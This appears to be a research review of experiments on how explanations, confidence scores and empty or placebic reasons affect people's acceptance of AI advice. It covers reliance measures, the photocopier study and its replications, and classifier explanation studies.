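# Experiments on how confident tone and explanations affect trust in AI advice

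## How acceptance of AI advice is measured

AI systems now advise people on many kinds of decisions. A dermatologist may see a program's assessment of a skin lesion before deciding on a biopsy, a lender may see a recommendation to reject an applicant, and anyone with a phone can ask a chatbot whether a claim is true. The person usually makes the final decision, but the advice usually comes with something more, such as reasons, a percentage for the system's confidence, or an assured tone. Researchers in psychology and human-computer interaction have run many experiments, most of them since about 2020, on how these additions change what people decide.

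AI advice is sometimes wrong, so a useful measure of acceptance has to distinguish between accepting good advice and accepting bad advice. Several common measures don't. An explanation (any material that supports an answer, whether or not it reflects how the system reached it) helps people if it gets them to accept good advice they would otherwise have ignored. But if it also gets them to accept bad advice, they may gain nothing or end up worse off.

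### The judge-and-advisor design

Most of the experiments use a design that psychologists call the judge-advisor system. The participant, or judge, answers a question, sees the advice, and answers again. Psychologists first used this design to study how people take advice from other people. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) describes how later researchers replaced the human advisor with an AI.

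In a trial from *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), the participant read a profile of a person, chose between two possible predictions about that person, and rated their own confidence on a seven-point scale. The screen then showed an AI's prediction with an explanation in ordinary language. To check that the participant was reading, the researchers asked them to pick out the features that the AI had highlighted. The participant then made a final prediction and rated their confidence again.

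To measure the effect of an explanation, researchers randomly assign participants to two groups. Both groups get the same advice on the same cases, but only one gets the explanation, so a difference in their final answers suggests that the explanation had an effect. The researchers also know which pieces of advice are wrong, and often choose the cases to include a fixed number of errors.

Some experiments don't ask people for their own answer before showing them the AI's advice. Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making*, asked 121 people to decide on 12 loan applications, and showed the AI's recommendation from the start. Eight recommendations were right and four were wrong. One group saw only the recommendation, a second also saw how much money the system expected each choice to make or lose, and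 a third saw how heavily the system weighed each fact about the applicant. This one-step format is probably closer to everyday use, but it doesn't record what each person would have decided without the AI.

The two-step format is now standard. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments, of which 20 used the two-step format and four used the one-step format (some papers used both). Twenty of the 22 recruited lay people, and about a third simulated the AI instead of building one. The rest of this report is therefore mostly about non-experts with little at stake.

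In the two-step format, people may cling to their first answer. Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues compared the two formats in a task on predicting rearrest and saw no clear difference in accuracy. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) reanalysed those data in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* and thought the conclusion should be re-examined, because the best score a participant could have reached differed between the formats.

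### Trust and reliance

Trust is a person's belief that they can depend on a system when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Researchers usually measure this attitude with questionnaire items such as "I trust the agent". Reliance is what the person does with the advice, especially whether their final decision follows it. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) makes the same distinction between a willingness to be vulnerable and acting on an advisor's recommendation.

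Reported trust and reliance can differ because a questionnaire usually collects one impression of the whole system, while people decide whether to rely on it case by case. People also follow advice to save time or effort, as Ibrahim and colleagues point out, and someone with no better option may follow a system they distrust. A person can also give high ratings to a system that only agrees with them and has never changed their mind.

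The evidence on how often self-reported trust matches behaviour is mixed. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* (Love, Gronau and colleagues, 2024) cites one experiment in which the two matched well and two in which they did not. In one of those two, people's estimates of a decision aid's reliability did not match how much they used it. In the other, people answered comprehension questions with a chatbot's help, and the gap between reported trust and behaviour was large enough that the experimenters named it the "trust reliance paradox". A higher trust score is therefore weak evidence that people's decisions changed.

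### Measures of behaviour

The simplest behavioural measure is the agreement rate, the share of cases in which the person's final answer matches the system's. It doesn't require participants to answer before seeing the advice, but it is easy to misread. For example, participants might agree with a system in 72% of cases when people with no AI would have picked the same answers in 60%. Most of that agreement would then have occurred without the advice.

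There are two ways to avoid this problem. One is to collect a first answer and look only at cases where it differed from the advice. The switch fraction is the share of those cases in which the person changes to the system's answer. Cases where the first answer matched the advice add very little. In a pilot with ten students for *Algorithm, Expert, or Both?* (2024), nobody changed an answer that the advice had confirmed. The main experiment then showed advice only when it contradicted the participant's answer, and told participants that it would.

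The other way is to include a control group that works without AI, as Sunnie Kim and colleagues did in their 2024 experiment on hedged answers. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) show in *Beyond AI advice* how to estimate movement from such a group. In the example above, 40% of the unaided group disagreed with the system, so agreement could rise by at most 40 points. It rose by 12, so the estimated acceptance rate among people who would have disagreed is 12/40, or 30%. This is a net figure for a group and can't show which individuals moved.

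When the answer is a number, researchers can measure how far a person moves as well as whether they move. The usual measure is the weight on advice:

weight on advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

*Sleep Deprivation and Advice Taking* gives the example of a person who guesses that the flight from Paris to Amsterdam is 400 km, sees advice of 500 km, and settles on 450 km. The person moved 50 km of the 100 km toward the advice, so the weight is 0.5. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it fully.

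The weight can't be computed when the advice equals the first estimate, because the formula's denominator is zero. *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information* leaves out 16 such trials, 2% of the total. People sometimes overshoot the advice, and researchers commonly record those weights as 1. Many papers also take absolute values of the numerator and denominator, which hides whether a person moved toward the advice or away from it. With absolute values, a person who went from 400 km down to 350 km after hearing 500 km would score 0.5, the same as someone who went up to 450 km, unless the researchers removed the case.

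An average weight can also be misleading. Love and colleagues describe a person who keeps their own estimate on 70% of trials and fully adopts the advice on the other 30%. The mean weight is 0.3, but the person never moves 30% of the way toward the advice. Earlier work with human advisors had found this kind of mixture, with peaks at 0, 0.5 and 1. But in Love and colleagues' experiment, where 89 people judged the proportions of two colours in a display, a simple averaging model fitted best.

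*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* pools 129 datasets with 17,296 people. They moved their estimates 32% of the way towards the advice even when the advisor's description suggested low quality, compared with 37% for a neutral description and 48% for one that suggested high quality.

None of these measures accounts for whether the advice was correct, so researchers use three more terms. Overreliance is accepting wrong advice, underreliance is rejecting correct advice, and appropriate reliance is accepting correct advice and rejecting wrong advice.

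| Measure | How to compute it | Needs each person's first answer |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | final answers matching the advice / all cases | no |
| Switch fraction | changes to the system's answer / cases where the first answer differed | yes |
| Weight on advice | (final − initial) / (advice − initial) | yes |
| Overreliance rate | wrong advice followed / wrong advice given | no |
| Underreliance rate | right advice rejected / right advice given | no |
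| Relative AI reliance | changes to right advice / cases with a wrong first answer and right advice | yes |
| Relative self-reliance | right first answers kept / cases with a right first answer and wrong advice | yes |

Papers do not all use these names for the same calculation. If a person starts with a wrong answer, sees the same wrong answer from the system, and keeps it, the older convention described by Raees and Papangelis counts this as overreliance, even though the advice changed nothing. The two "relative" measures exclude this case. Of the 22 experiments they reviewed, ten used the older convention and ten used the relative measures. They also list another version of the overreliance rate, which is the number of right first answers changed to wrong ones, divided by the number of cases where the person and the system initially disagreed.

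The measured rate of acceptance can depend heavily on which cases are counted. In the loan experiment, participants given no explanation followed 62% of the wrong recommendations, but this figure can overstate reliance on the AI because it includes people who would have made the same mistake alone. Berger and colleagues pooled ten datasets, with over 41,000 judgments, and counted only cases where the person and the AI initially disagreed. In those cases, people adopted wrong advice 20% of the time. The two rates also come from different tasks, which may explain part of the gap.

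All of these measures are hard to apply to chatbots. Ibrahim and colleagues note that agreement rates and switch fractions require a single answer that is either right or wrong, whereas a chatbot's reply can be right in one sentence and wrong in the next, and a user may accept one part and ignore another. A long conversation also has no single moment of acceptance. Experimenters have mostly avoided these problems by having people judge factual statements as true or false with a language model's help. This makes the results easy to count but leaves out much of what people use chatbots for.

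### Readiness to accept and ability to discriminate

The way advice is presented can make people more willing to accept whatever the system recommends, or better at telling right advice from wrong. Either effect can make people accept right advice more often, so reporting only how often they do so does not show which effect occurred.

An invented example makes the difference plain. People choose between two options, and half of the advice is right. When the advice comes bare, they accept 70% of the right advice and 50% of the wrong advice. With two options, rejecting wrong advice means choosing the right answer, so accuracy is half of 70% plus half of 50%, or 60%. Now the system adds an explanation, and acceptance rises to 80% for right advice and 60% for wrong advice. Accuracy is half of 80% plus half of 40%, which is 60% again. Overall acceptance has gone up by ten points and the decisions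 are no better. (Had more than half of the advice been right, the same shift would have raised accuracy.)

A different explanation might raise acceptance of right advice to 80% but lower acceptance of wrong advice to 40%. Overall acceptance would stay at 60%, the same as with advice alone, but accuracy would rise to 70%. A researcher who tracked only overall acceptance would report that the explanation had no effect.

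| Presentation | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Overall acceptance | Accuracy | Sensitivity (d′) | Criterion (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare advice | 70% | 50% | 60% | 60% | 0.52 | −0.26 |
| Explanation that raises readiness | 80% | 60% | 70% | 60% | 0.59 | −0.55 |
| Explanation that helps people discriminate | 80% | 40% | 60% | 70% | 1.09 | −0.29 |

The last two columns come from signal detection theory, a branch of statistics for tasks in which people must pick out a signal from noise. Here the signal is right advice. Sensitivity, written d′, expresses how well a person separates right advice from wrong. The criterion, c, expresses their general leaning: below zero they tend to accept, above zero they tend to reject. With R for the acceptance rate of right advice and W for that of wrong advice, the formulas are

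d′ = z(R) − z(W)

c = −½ [z(R) + z(W)]

where z turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve (50% becomes 0, and 84% becomes about 1). The explanation that raises readiness moves the criterion a long way and sensitivity hardly at all. The small rise in d′ comes from the shape of the curve, on which the step from 70% to 80% is slightly longer than the step from 50% to 60%. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) puts overreliance in these terms, as a criterion too lenient for the stakes, with reflexive suspicion as the opposite fault.

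The loan experiment's results resembled the invented case. Participants who also saw the predicted profit or loss followed 70.9% of the wrong recommendations, compared with 62.0% for those who saw only the recommendation. They followed about 84% of the right ones, compared with about 80% for the other group, a figure implied by the reported averages. The two groups' accuracy was nearly the same, at 65.5% and 65.9%. This was a small pilot and the difference on wrong advice was not statistically significant (p = 0.14), so it is weak evidence for the pattern. Jakubik and colleagues also show that accuracy can vary widely at the same acceptance rate. If two thirds of the advice is right and a person follows two thirds of it, their accuracy can be anywhere between 33% and 100%, depending on which third they reject.

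Guo and colleagues object to the usual definition of appropriate reliance because it classifies each decision by its outcome, so a sensible decision that turns out badly counts the same as a careless one. They define reliance as the probability of following the AI when it and the person disagree, and compare participants with an ideal decision-maker who makes the best use of the available information. They then restrict the ideal decision-maker to the participants' acceptance rate. The resulting drop in the ideal decision-maker's performance is the loss from accepting too much or too little advice. The remaining gap between the participants and this restricted ideal is the loss from accepting advice on the wrong items.

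They applied this to an experiment by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered law-school admission questions with AI help. Participants accepted more advice than was ideal, but this hurt their performance very little. Nearly all of the loss came from accepting advice on the wrong questions. In the ten datasets of Berger and colleagues, people leaned the other way. When they disagreed with the AI, they took its advice 34% of the time if it was right and 20% if it was wrong. Using the formulas above, those pooled rates give a criterion of about +0.63, a clear leaning towards rejection, and a sensitivity of only about 0.43. In both analyses, people had trouble telling right advice from wrong.

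## Explanations that give no reason

An explanation should help people tell right advice from wrong if they read it and think about whether it holds up. A common claim is that they do neither, and that the mere presence of an explanation makes them more willing to accept the advice. Researchers test this claim with "placebic" explanations, which have the form of a reason but give no real one. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) traces the idea to a 1970s experiment at a photocopier.

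### The photocopier experiment

In *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*, Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978) studied 120 people about to use a copier at the City University of New York. An experimenter with 5 or 20 pages asked to go first, giving some people no reason, others an empty reason ("because I have to make copies"), and the rest a real one ("because I'm in a rush"). The favour counted as small if the person had more pages to copy than the experimenter, and as large if the person had fewer.

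Anyone who wants to use a copier has to make copies, so people who were listening should have treated the empty reason like no reason. Langer and colleagues predicted that people would instead follow a habit of agreeing to a favour when given any reason.

| Favour | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 60% of 15 people agreed | 93% of 15 | 94% of 16 |
| Large | 24% of 25 | 24% of 25 | 42% of 24 |

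For small favours, the empty reason worked as well as the real one. It had no effect for large favours, where the real reason seemed to help, though that difference was not statistically significant (p between 0.05 and 0.10). Langer and colleagues concluded that people act from habit until a request requires some effort, and then start to pay attention to the reason.

Later writers often left out the second half of this finding. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, for example, wrote that people had accepted almost any request with the general form of an explanation, when three quarters of those asked for a large favour with an empty reason refused. The statistician Andrew Gelman (2024), in *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness*, quotes that passage and recalculates the results. With both sizes of favour pooled, the empty reason raised agreement from 37.5% to 50%, a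 gain of 12.5 points with a standard error of 11. For small favours alone, the gain was 33 points, with a standard error of 14. The explanation based on habit and attention depends on the difference between the gains for small and large favours, which was also 33 points but had a standard error of 19. The data are therefore only just strong enough to suggest that empty reasons work for small favours, and too noisy to establish that they stop working for large ones.

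Other weaknesses in the design were that one of the two experimenters knew the hypotheses and that the size of the favour depended partly on how much copying each person had brought. A second experiment, by post, tested whether people were more likely to return a pointless questionnaire if the covering letter had a familiar form. Physicians were more likely to return it (55% against 32% with an unfamiliar form), but people picked from the phone book were less likely to (20% against 37%).

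In *Mindlessness or mindfulness*, Folkes (1985) tested three more groups at copying machines, of 82, 42 and 96 people. People agreed less often when the reason was "because I don't want to wait" than when it was "because I feel really sick". In the second and third groups, reasons like "because I don't want to wait" also did worse than the requests Langer and colleagues had used, and neither group reproduced the original result. This suggests that people listened to the reason and that a poor one could make them less likely to agree. Langer and colleagues answered that people are "sometimes mindful and sometimes not", a much weaker claim than the one that made their experiment famous. Folkes had changed the wording, so this was only a partial replication. Gelman searched for other replications and did not find an exact one.

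### Applying the claim to machines

Nobody at the copier was getting advice or judging how competent the experimenter was. To apply the claim to AI advice, one needs a further argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. People take an explanation as a sign that the system is competent.
2. They do not check what the explanation contains.
3. So an empty explanation raises acceptance as much as a real one.

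Jakubik and colleagues, drawing on earlier work, describe the first two steps together. They say people see explanations as a general sign of competence and then follow the recommendations without vetting them. The conclusion holds only if nearly everyone skips the vetting. If a fair number of people check, a real explanation should do better than an empty one, and an obviously bad explanation might do worse than none.

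### Explanations as a sign of competence

In the 1980s and 1990s, companies used expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists, and many of these could explain their conclusions. In *The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice*, Ye and Johnson (1995) had 20 practising auditors evaluate the output of a simulated expert system. They compared three types of explanation: a trace, which lists the steps the system took; a justification, which gives the grounds for a step; and a strategy, which describes the overall plan. Explanations made the advice more acceptable, and justifications changed the auditors' attitudes most. Because the type mattered, the auditors were probably responding to the content of the explanations, and not just treating any explanation as a sign of competence. But the sample was small, and the study did not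 test an explanation that gave no reason.

People also drew conclusions from the source and format of advice. In *Persuasiveness of expert systems* (1998), 84 participants considered expert systems more objective and rational than human advisers who gave the same arguments. They also thought a problem was easier when the advice supposedly came from an expert system and appeared as if-then rules. So a technical look may cause some of the effect that the first premise attributes to explanations.

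A more direct test is to ask people how accurate they think a system is, with and without explanations. Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) did this in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*. They showed 60 students 40 photographs that a simulated system had labelled as cats or dogs. The labels were right 95% of the time for some students and 70% for others. One group saw only the labels. A second group also saw red boxes over distinguishing features such as ears and snouts, and a third saw boxes over the background or a plain patch of fur. The researchers had drawn all the boxes by hand. Afterwards the students guessed whether the system would label each of 50 new photographs correctly, and then estimated its accuracy as a percentage.

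Students who saw sensible boxes did not rate the system as more accurate than students who saw none. Those who saw meaningless boxes rated it lower than the group without boxes, both in their guesses about new photographs (p < 0.001) and in their percentage estimates (p < 0.05). The first premise predicts that both kinds of box would raise the ratings, and neither did. However, anyone can see whether a photograph shows a cat, so the students could judge the system by its answers and had little need for another sign of competence. Nourani and colleagues also measured only what the students thought of the system, so the results do not show whether anyone would have followed its advice.

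### Whether people check the content

Dijkstra (1999), in *User agreement with incorrect expert system advice*, studied how people responded when an expert system was wrong. Of 71 participants, 36 agreed with the incorrect advice every time and 35 disagreed at least once. Those who always agreed reported less mental effort, remembered less, and found the cases easier. Dijkstra concluded that they had hardly studied the advice and had trusted the system instead. This fits the elaboration likelihood model, a theory of persuasion in which people who do not put effort into weighing an argument rely on superficial cues, such as who is making it.

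Dijkstra sorted participants into these two groups by their own answers, so the groups may have differed in other ways from the start. Someone who knew little about the subject, or who thought the wrong advice was obviously right, would also have spent little effort on it. About half of the participants did reject the advice at least once.

Real explanations do not always prompt people to check the AI's advice either. In Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues' *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, 218 people rated six job applicants with the help of an AI whose scores were accurate for three applicants and 40% too low for the other three. People who saw explanations stayed closer to the inaccurate scores than people who did not, although the researchers had expected explanations to help people notice the low scores. Explanations made little difference when the scores were accurate. *Adjust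 for Trust* (2025) similarly reports that people in earlier experiments tended to believe long written explanations if they sounded plausible, without looking closely at their accuracy or logic.

In other experiments, people did check the content of explanations. Nourani and colleagues asked students to rate how well each set of boxes explained the label, which practically forced them to look at the content, and the students then judged the system more harshly when the boxes were meaningless. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), some participants said they took logical fallacies in an explanation as a sign that the system's decision was unreliable. The second premise therefore seems true of some people some of the time, which is not enough to support the conclusion.

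### Empty explanations compared with real ones

Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) tested the conclusion directly in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, adapting the photocopier design to a mock-up of a nutrition app. Thirty people, all with a background in IT, planned a day's meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight and liked salad least. The app recommended salad for lunch. Ten people saw no explanations, and ten saw empty ones, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm." The other ten read how the app used the details to work out calories and nutritional values, and how certain each recommendation was.

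Participants rated their trust in the algorithm and its recommendations on a scale from 1 to 5. The median rating was 3 in the group without explanations, 4 in the group with empty ones and 5 in the group with real ones. Nobody in the group without explanations chose the salad, compared with four people in each of the other groups. Eiband and colleagues reported these results without significance tests because the groups were so small. Fisher's exact test, which is standard for small samples, gives a p-value of about 0.09 for the difference between none out of ten and four out of ten.

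The empty explanations also contained more than intended. One told people that the recommended meal would give them the best result because the algorithm had calculated it. Although this was a poor reason, it clearly promised a good result, and participants in this group mentioned that promise when they explained their choices. The group without explanations apparently saw no such promise, which could account for the difference in the meals the two groups chose. Three people in the empty-explanation group said they had too little information to overrule the mother's tastes, so at least some noticed that something was missing.

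Ooge, Kato and Verbert, in *Explaining Recommendations in E-Learning*, used a cleaner empty explanation and got a different result. They randomly assigned 37 pupils aged 13 to 18 to three versions of Wiski, a website that recommended mathematics exercises. One version gave real explanations for its recommendations, one gave no explanation, and one gave only the empty explanation that "this is what Wiski's algorithm calculated". Pupils who got real explanations scored higher than both other groups on a combined measure of trust, which included perceived competence and transparency. The empty explanation did not differ significantly from no explanation on any measure, but with only 12 or 13 pupils in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

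Those two experiments relied mainly on questionnaires, but *My, my, how can I resist you?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2023) measured changes of mind. Eighty people guessed whether ten old Eurovision songs had finished first or last, then saw predictions from a simulated AI that was right half the time. Half of the participants also read explanations that ChatGPT had written around a randomly chosen line of the lyrics. These sounded like reasons but did not reflect how the system had reached its answer, as with an unfaithful reasoning trace from a language model. When the AI disagreed with them, people switched to its answer about 8% of the time, with or without the explanations. Only seven people with explanations and ten without ever switched, so an effect would have been hard to detect. Reported trust was slightly higher with the explanations, but only 31 people completed the trust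 questionnaire.

*On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (Lai and Tan, 2018) provides the best evidence that empty explanations change behaviour. Participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Unaided people were right 51.1% of the time, about the same as guessing, while the machine was right 87% of the time. Each condition had 80 people, and each person judged 20 reviews. Some saw only the machine's prediction. Others also saw highlights on the ten words that had counted most in the prediction, and another group saw highlights on ten words chosen at random.

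Random highlighting raised agreement with the machine significantly, to 73.4%. Real highlighting raised it further, to 78.7% (p < 0.001 for the difference between the two). With R and W again as the acceptance rates for right and wrong advice,

accuracy = 0.87R + 0.13(1 − W)

agreement = 0.87R + 0.13W

People who saw only the prediction were 61.9% accurate, and they followed right predictions at least slightly more often than wrong ones. Based on the formulas, their agreement rate was therefore about 66% or lower. Random highlighting raised agreement by at least 7 points and real highlighting by about 5 more, so more than half of the total rise came from highlights that carried no information.

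The real highlights did little to help people spot errors. People who saw them were 72.5% accurate, which by the same formulas implies that they followed about 79% of the right predictions and 74% of the wrong ones. Lai and Tan found no significant difference between these two rates, but they did find one in the group with random highlighting.

Lai and Tan found a similar effect with numbers. People followed the machine's advice more often when the screen gave its accuracy as approximately 50% than when it gave no figure, even though 50% is no better than chance when there are two possible answers. When the researchers added that this meant the machine was correct 5 out of 10 times, agreement fell by about 10 points, to roughly where it had been with no figure. The information was the same, but people seem to have understood it better in this form.

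That may also explain why meaningless highlights raised trust in the machine in the hotel experiment and lowered it in the one with cats and dogs. Few people know which words indicate a fake review, so randomly chosen words look as plausible as any others, whereas most people can tell that a patch of grass does not identify a dog. If so, empty explanations work best when people cannot judge the reasons for themselves, which is also when they are most likely to want advice. The two experiments are only tentative evidence for this because they used different tasks and measures. A proper test would use a single task and vary how easy the explanations are to judge.

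Eiband and colleagues recommend that researchers compare real explanations with empty ones as well as with none. Without the empty explanations, researchers cannot tell whether a rise in acceptance comes from an explanation's content or its mere presence. Much of the work on classifier recommendations has this problem, including the 2021 experiments by Bansal and colleagues.

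## Explanations attached to classifier recommendations

To test whether a good explanation helps people catch a system's mistakes, researchers have mostly used classifiers, which are programs that sort cases into categories, such as positive and negative reviews. Experiments with empty explanations cannot answer this question. Most of the experiments below date from 2020 to 2023 and used systems that were either simulated or far weaker than current ones. The experiments' results conflict, which has led to two competing accounts of how people use explanations.

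### Types of explanation

A classifier works from features, pieces of information such as the words in a review or the grades on a CV. The most common explanations show which features counted most towards a prediction. LIME, a widely used program, estimates this after the classifier has given its answer, and the screen highlights the influential words. Hunsicker and colleagues used a bar for each feature instead. People can compare either format with the original material. One chart in the hiring experiment showed an applicant's English as a weakness although the CV listed fluent English, which should make an attentive reader doubt the score.

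Other explanations are if-then rules. An "anchor" is a short rule that determines the prediction for a particular case, so that changing the case's other details would not change the prediction. The user can judge whether the few facts in the rule are a sensible basis for the decision.

A confidence score is the classifier's estimate of how likely it is to be right, given without a reason. It should help people judge when to be careful, but this works only if the scores are calibrated, meaning that they match how often the classifier is right.

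A system can also show similar cases. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) compared this approach with a more rule-like one. Participants looked at photographs of food and decided whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients on the plate. A simulated AI, right 75% of the time, recommended an answer. One version showed four other plates, presented as similar. For a plate of churros with chocolate, it showed sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, which revealed its mistake. The other version listed the main ingredients it had recognised.

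People caught the AI's errors better with the similar plates, but they trusted and preferred the ingredient lists. In a separate experiment, where people only had to predict what the AI would decide, they preferred the similar plates. Researchers had often tested explanations with prediction tasks like this one, which force people to study the explanation, while someone deciding about the food itself may hardly look at it.

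### More agreement with right and wrong answers

By 2020, several experiments had found that people made better decisions when an AI explained its predictions. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noted in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that in these experiments the AI alone was more accurate than people using it. In Zhang, Liao and Bellamy's 2020 experiment on predicting incomes, for example, people alone were right 65% of the time, the model 75%, and people with the model 73%. When the AI is more accurate than people, anything that makes them agree with it more often tends to raise their accuracy, even if it doesn't help them recognize when the AI is wrong.

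Bansal and colleagues therefore chose cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people. Participants judged whether 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews were positive or negative, and the AI was right on 84% of each set. Other participants answered 20 four-option logic questions from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT), and the AI was right on 65%. Everyone with AI help saw its recommendation from the start and learned after each case whether their own answer was right. In the review tasks, people earned a bonus for exceeding 90% accuracy, which they could not do by copying the AI. The researchers recruited 1,626 people online and kept about 100 per condition after screening.

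Some participants worked alone, and others saw the AI's recommendation with a confidence score. The remaining groups also saw an explanation. For the reviews this was highlighted text, and for the LSAT it was a written argument of one or two sentences. Some explanations supported only the AI's answer, while others also supported its second choice.

In all three tasks, people helped by the AI were more accurate than people or the AI alone. On beer reviews, they reached 89% accuracy when shown the AI's confidence score, compared with 82% for people alone and 84% for the AI alone. When they were also shown an explanation of the AI's answer, they reached 88%, which was not significantly different (p = 0.24). Explanations made no significant difference to overall accuracy on book reviews or LSAT questions either.

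These averages combined two opposite effects. Explanations tended to make people more accurate when the AI was right, but made them less accurate on beer reviews and LSAT questions when it was wrong. Bansal and colleagues concluded that explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendations, whether or not they were correct.

On the book reviews, by contrast, the explanation improved performance by 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could see the AI's mistakes themselves and so learned to rely on it less. In a sample of comments, 30% of participants in that task said they mostly ignored the AI, compared with 23% for beer reviews and 11% for the LSAT.

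The way the researchers made the explanations probably contributed to the main result. For the LSAT, they condensed a preparation book's reasons for the right answers, then wrote arguments for the wrong answers in the same style. So the experiment tested how people respond to a competent argument for a wrong answer, which may differ from how they respond to an account of the AI's actual reasoning. The highlights could also be one-sided. If a review began with praise and ended with criticism, a reader who stopped at the highlighted praise would miss the criticism.

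To counter this, the researchers tried explaining both possible answers whenever the AI's confidence was below a threshold. For the reviews, they set the threshold at the median, and seven of the AI's eight mistakes in each set fell in the low-confidence half. People agreed with the AI less often on those cases when they saw both explanations, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly. Eighteen of the 25 low-confidence recommendations were right, so people still had to work out which seven to reject. This fits Guo and colleagues' reanalysis of the LSAT data, which traced nearly all of the loss to accepting advice on the wrong questions.

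Every group with AI help saw a confidence score, so the experiment measures only what explanations add to such a score. The explanations may have had little left to add, since some participants had worked out their own cut-offs, such as following the AI whenever its confidence was above 85%. Of those who saw explanations and described how they used the AI, 42% mentioned the explanations, but only 5% said they had used them to check the AI's reasoning.

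### Little effect on lay people's accuracy

*Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues, 2020) compared AI advice with and without explanations. Half of the 300 participants predicted from census data whether a person had a high income, and the other half predicted whether a criminal defendant would reoffend within two years. In each task, 50 people worked alone, 50 saw an AI's prediction, and 50 saw the prediction with an anchor rule as an explanation. Each person judged 50 cases and got feedback after every one. The AI was right about 84% of the time on incomes and 69% on reoffending.

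For predictions of income, people were more accurate with the AI than without it, and the rule made no significant difference (p = 0.28). For predictions of reoffending, neither form of help had a significant effect. People followed right predictions more often than wrong ones, so they had some ability to tell them apart, but the rules did not significantly change that ability.

Only 14 of the 200 people with AI help were more accurate than the AI. In the reoffending task, ten of the 50 people who saw only the AI's predictions were more accurate than it, compared with three of the 50 who also saw rules. Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.07 for that difference, so it is at most a hint that the rules made people defer to the AI. Alufaisan and colleagues planned their sample size to detect a medium-sized effect, so they could easily have missed a small one in either direction.

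Evidence on clinicians gives little support to the idea that specialists are better at judging the reasons behind a prediction. Maia Jacobs and colleagues studied how a model's recommendations affected clinicians' choice of antidepressants. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) reports that explanations did not help the clinicians in that study detect incorrect recommendations.

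Explanations of a whole model may be more useful to experts than explanations of single predictions. Bansal and colleagues cite a model that predicted the risk of dying from pneumonia and had learned that a history of asthma lowers that risk. When medical experts saw how the model worked, they suspected the correlation was spurious.

### Scores for job applicants

Hunsicker and colleagues published the hiring experiment in 2026 but collected the data in 2022. Its results are consistent with those of the beer-review and LSAT experiments, but it used a finer measure. Participants rated each applicant's suitability from 0 to 100, so the researchers could see how far each rating was from the AI's score.

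The correct scores came from a pilot study in which six graduate students in organisational psychology rated the applicants. When the AI's score was 40 points too low, the bars that explained it were also one or two points too low on a scale from −2 to +2.

People could partly tell the inaccurate scores from the accurate ones. Their ratings were on average 27 points away from the inaccurate scores and 15 points from the accurate ones, and they found the inaccurate scores less expected. The bars described earlier kept people closer to the inaccurate scores, a statistically significant effect (p = 0.003). The bars also raised people's ratings of how well they understood the system from 2.58 to 3.04 out of 5. Reported trust and ratings of the system's competence hardly changed, so a questionnaire on trust would not have detected the effect on behaviour.

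Hunsicker and colleagues suggest two reasons why the bars were convincing. People may have taken the mere presence of an explanation as a sign that the system was trustworthy, or a feeling of understanding may have been enough to make them follow the score. People may also have treated the bars as evidence. Someone who read that an applicant had poor grades and poor English had a specific reason to give a low rating, even though the reason was false.

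The result needs replication because it came from an exploratory analysis. The researchers' main hypothesis about explanations had failed, although they had mentioned in their preregistration that explanations might convince people without helping them understand.

### When checking saves effort

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that earlier experiments used explanations that were hardly worth checking. In their account, a person who gets advice can accept it without thinking, solve the problem alone, or check the advice, perhaps using an explanation. Each option takes some effort and offers some chance of a right answer, and people tend to choose the one that seems most worthwhile, though not necessarily consciously.

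A simplified version of this account in symbols makes its predictions easier to follow. Let *b* be the value of a right answer, *p* the chance that the AI is right, *s* the effort of solving the problem, and *v* the effort of checking the explanation. Assume that people who solve or check never make mistakes, and that someone who finds an error then solves the problem. The options are worth:

relying = p × b

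solving alone = b − s

checking = b − v − (1 − p) × s

The invented numbers below use b = 10 and p = 0.8.

| Situation | s | v | Relying | Solving alone | Checking | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy problem, no explanation | 1 | – | 8 | 9 | – | Solving alone |
| Easy problem, clear explanation | 1 | 0.5 | 8 | 9 | 9.3 | Checking |
| Hard problem, no explanation | 5 | – | 8 | 5 | – | Relying |
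| Hard problem, clear explanation | 5 | 0.5 | 8 | 5 | 8.5 | Checking |
| Hard problem, laborious explanation | 5 | 2 | 8 | 5 | 7 | Relying |

On an easy problem, people find the AI's errors with or without an explanation, so the explanation has no effect on overreliance. On a hard problem, a clear explanation makes checking the AI's answer the best option, and overreliance falls. An explanation that takes a lot of effort to follow does not reduce overreliance, because relying on the AI is still better than checking it. Raising the stakes also reduces overreliance. For example, if a right answer to the hard problem is worth 50, solving it alone is worth 45 and relying on the AI is worth only 40.

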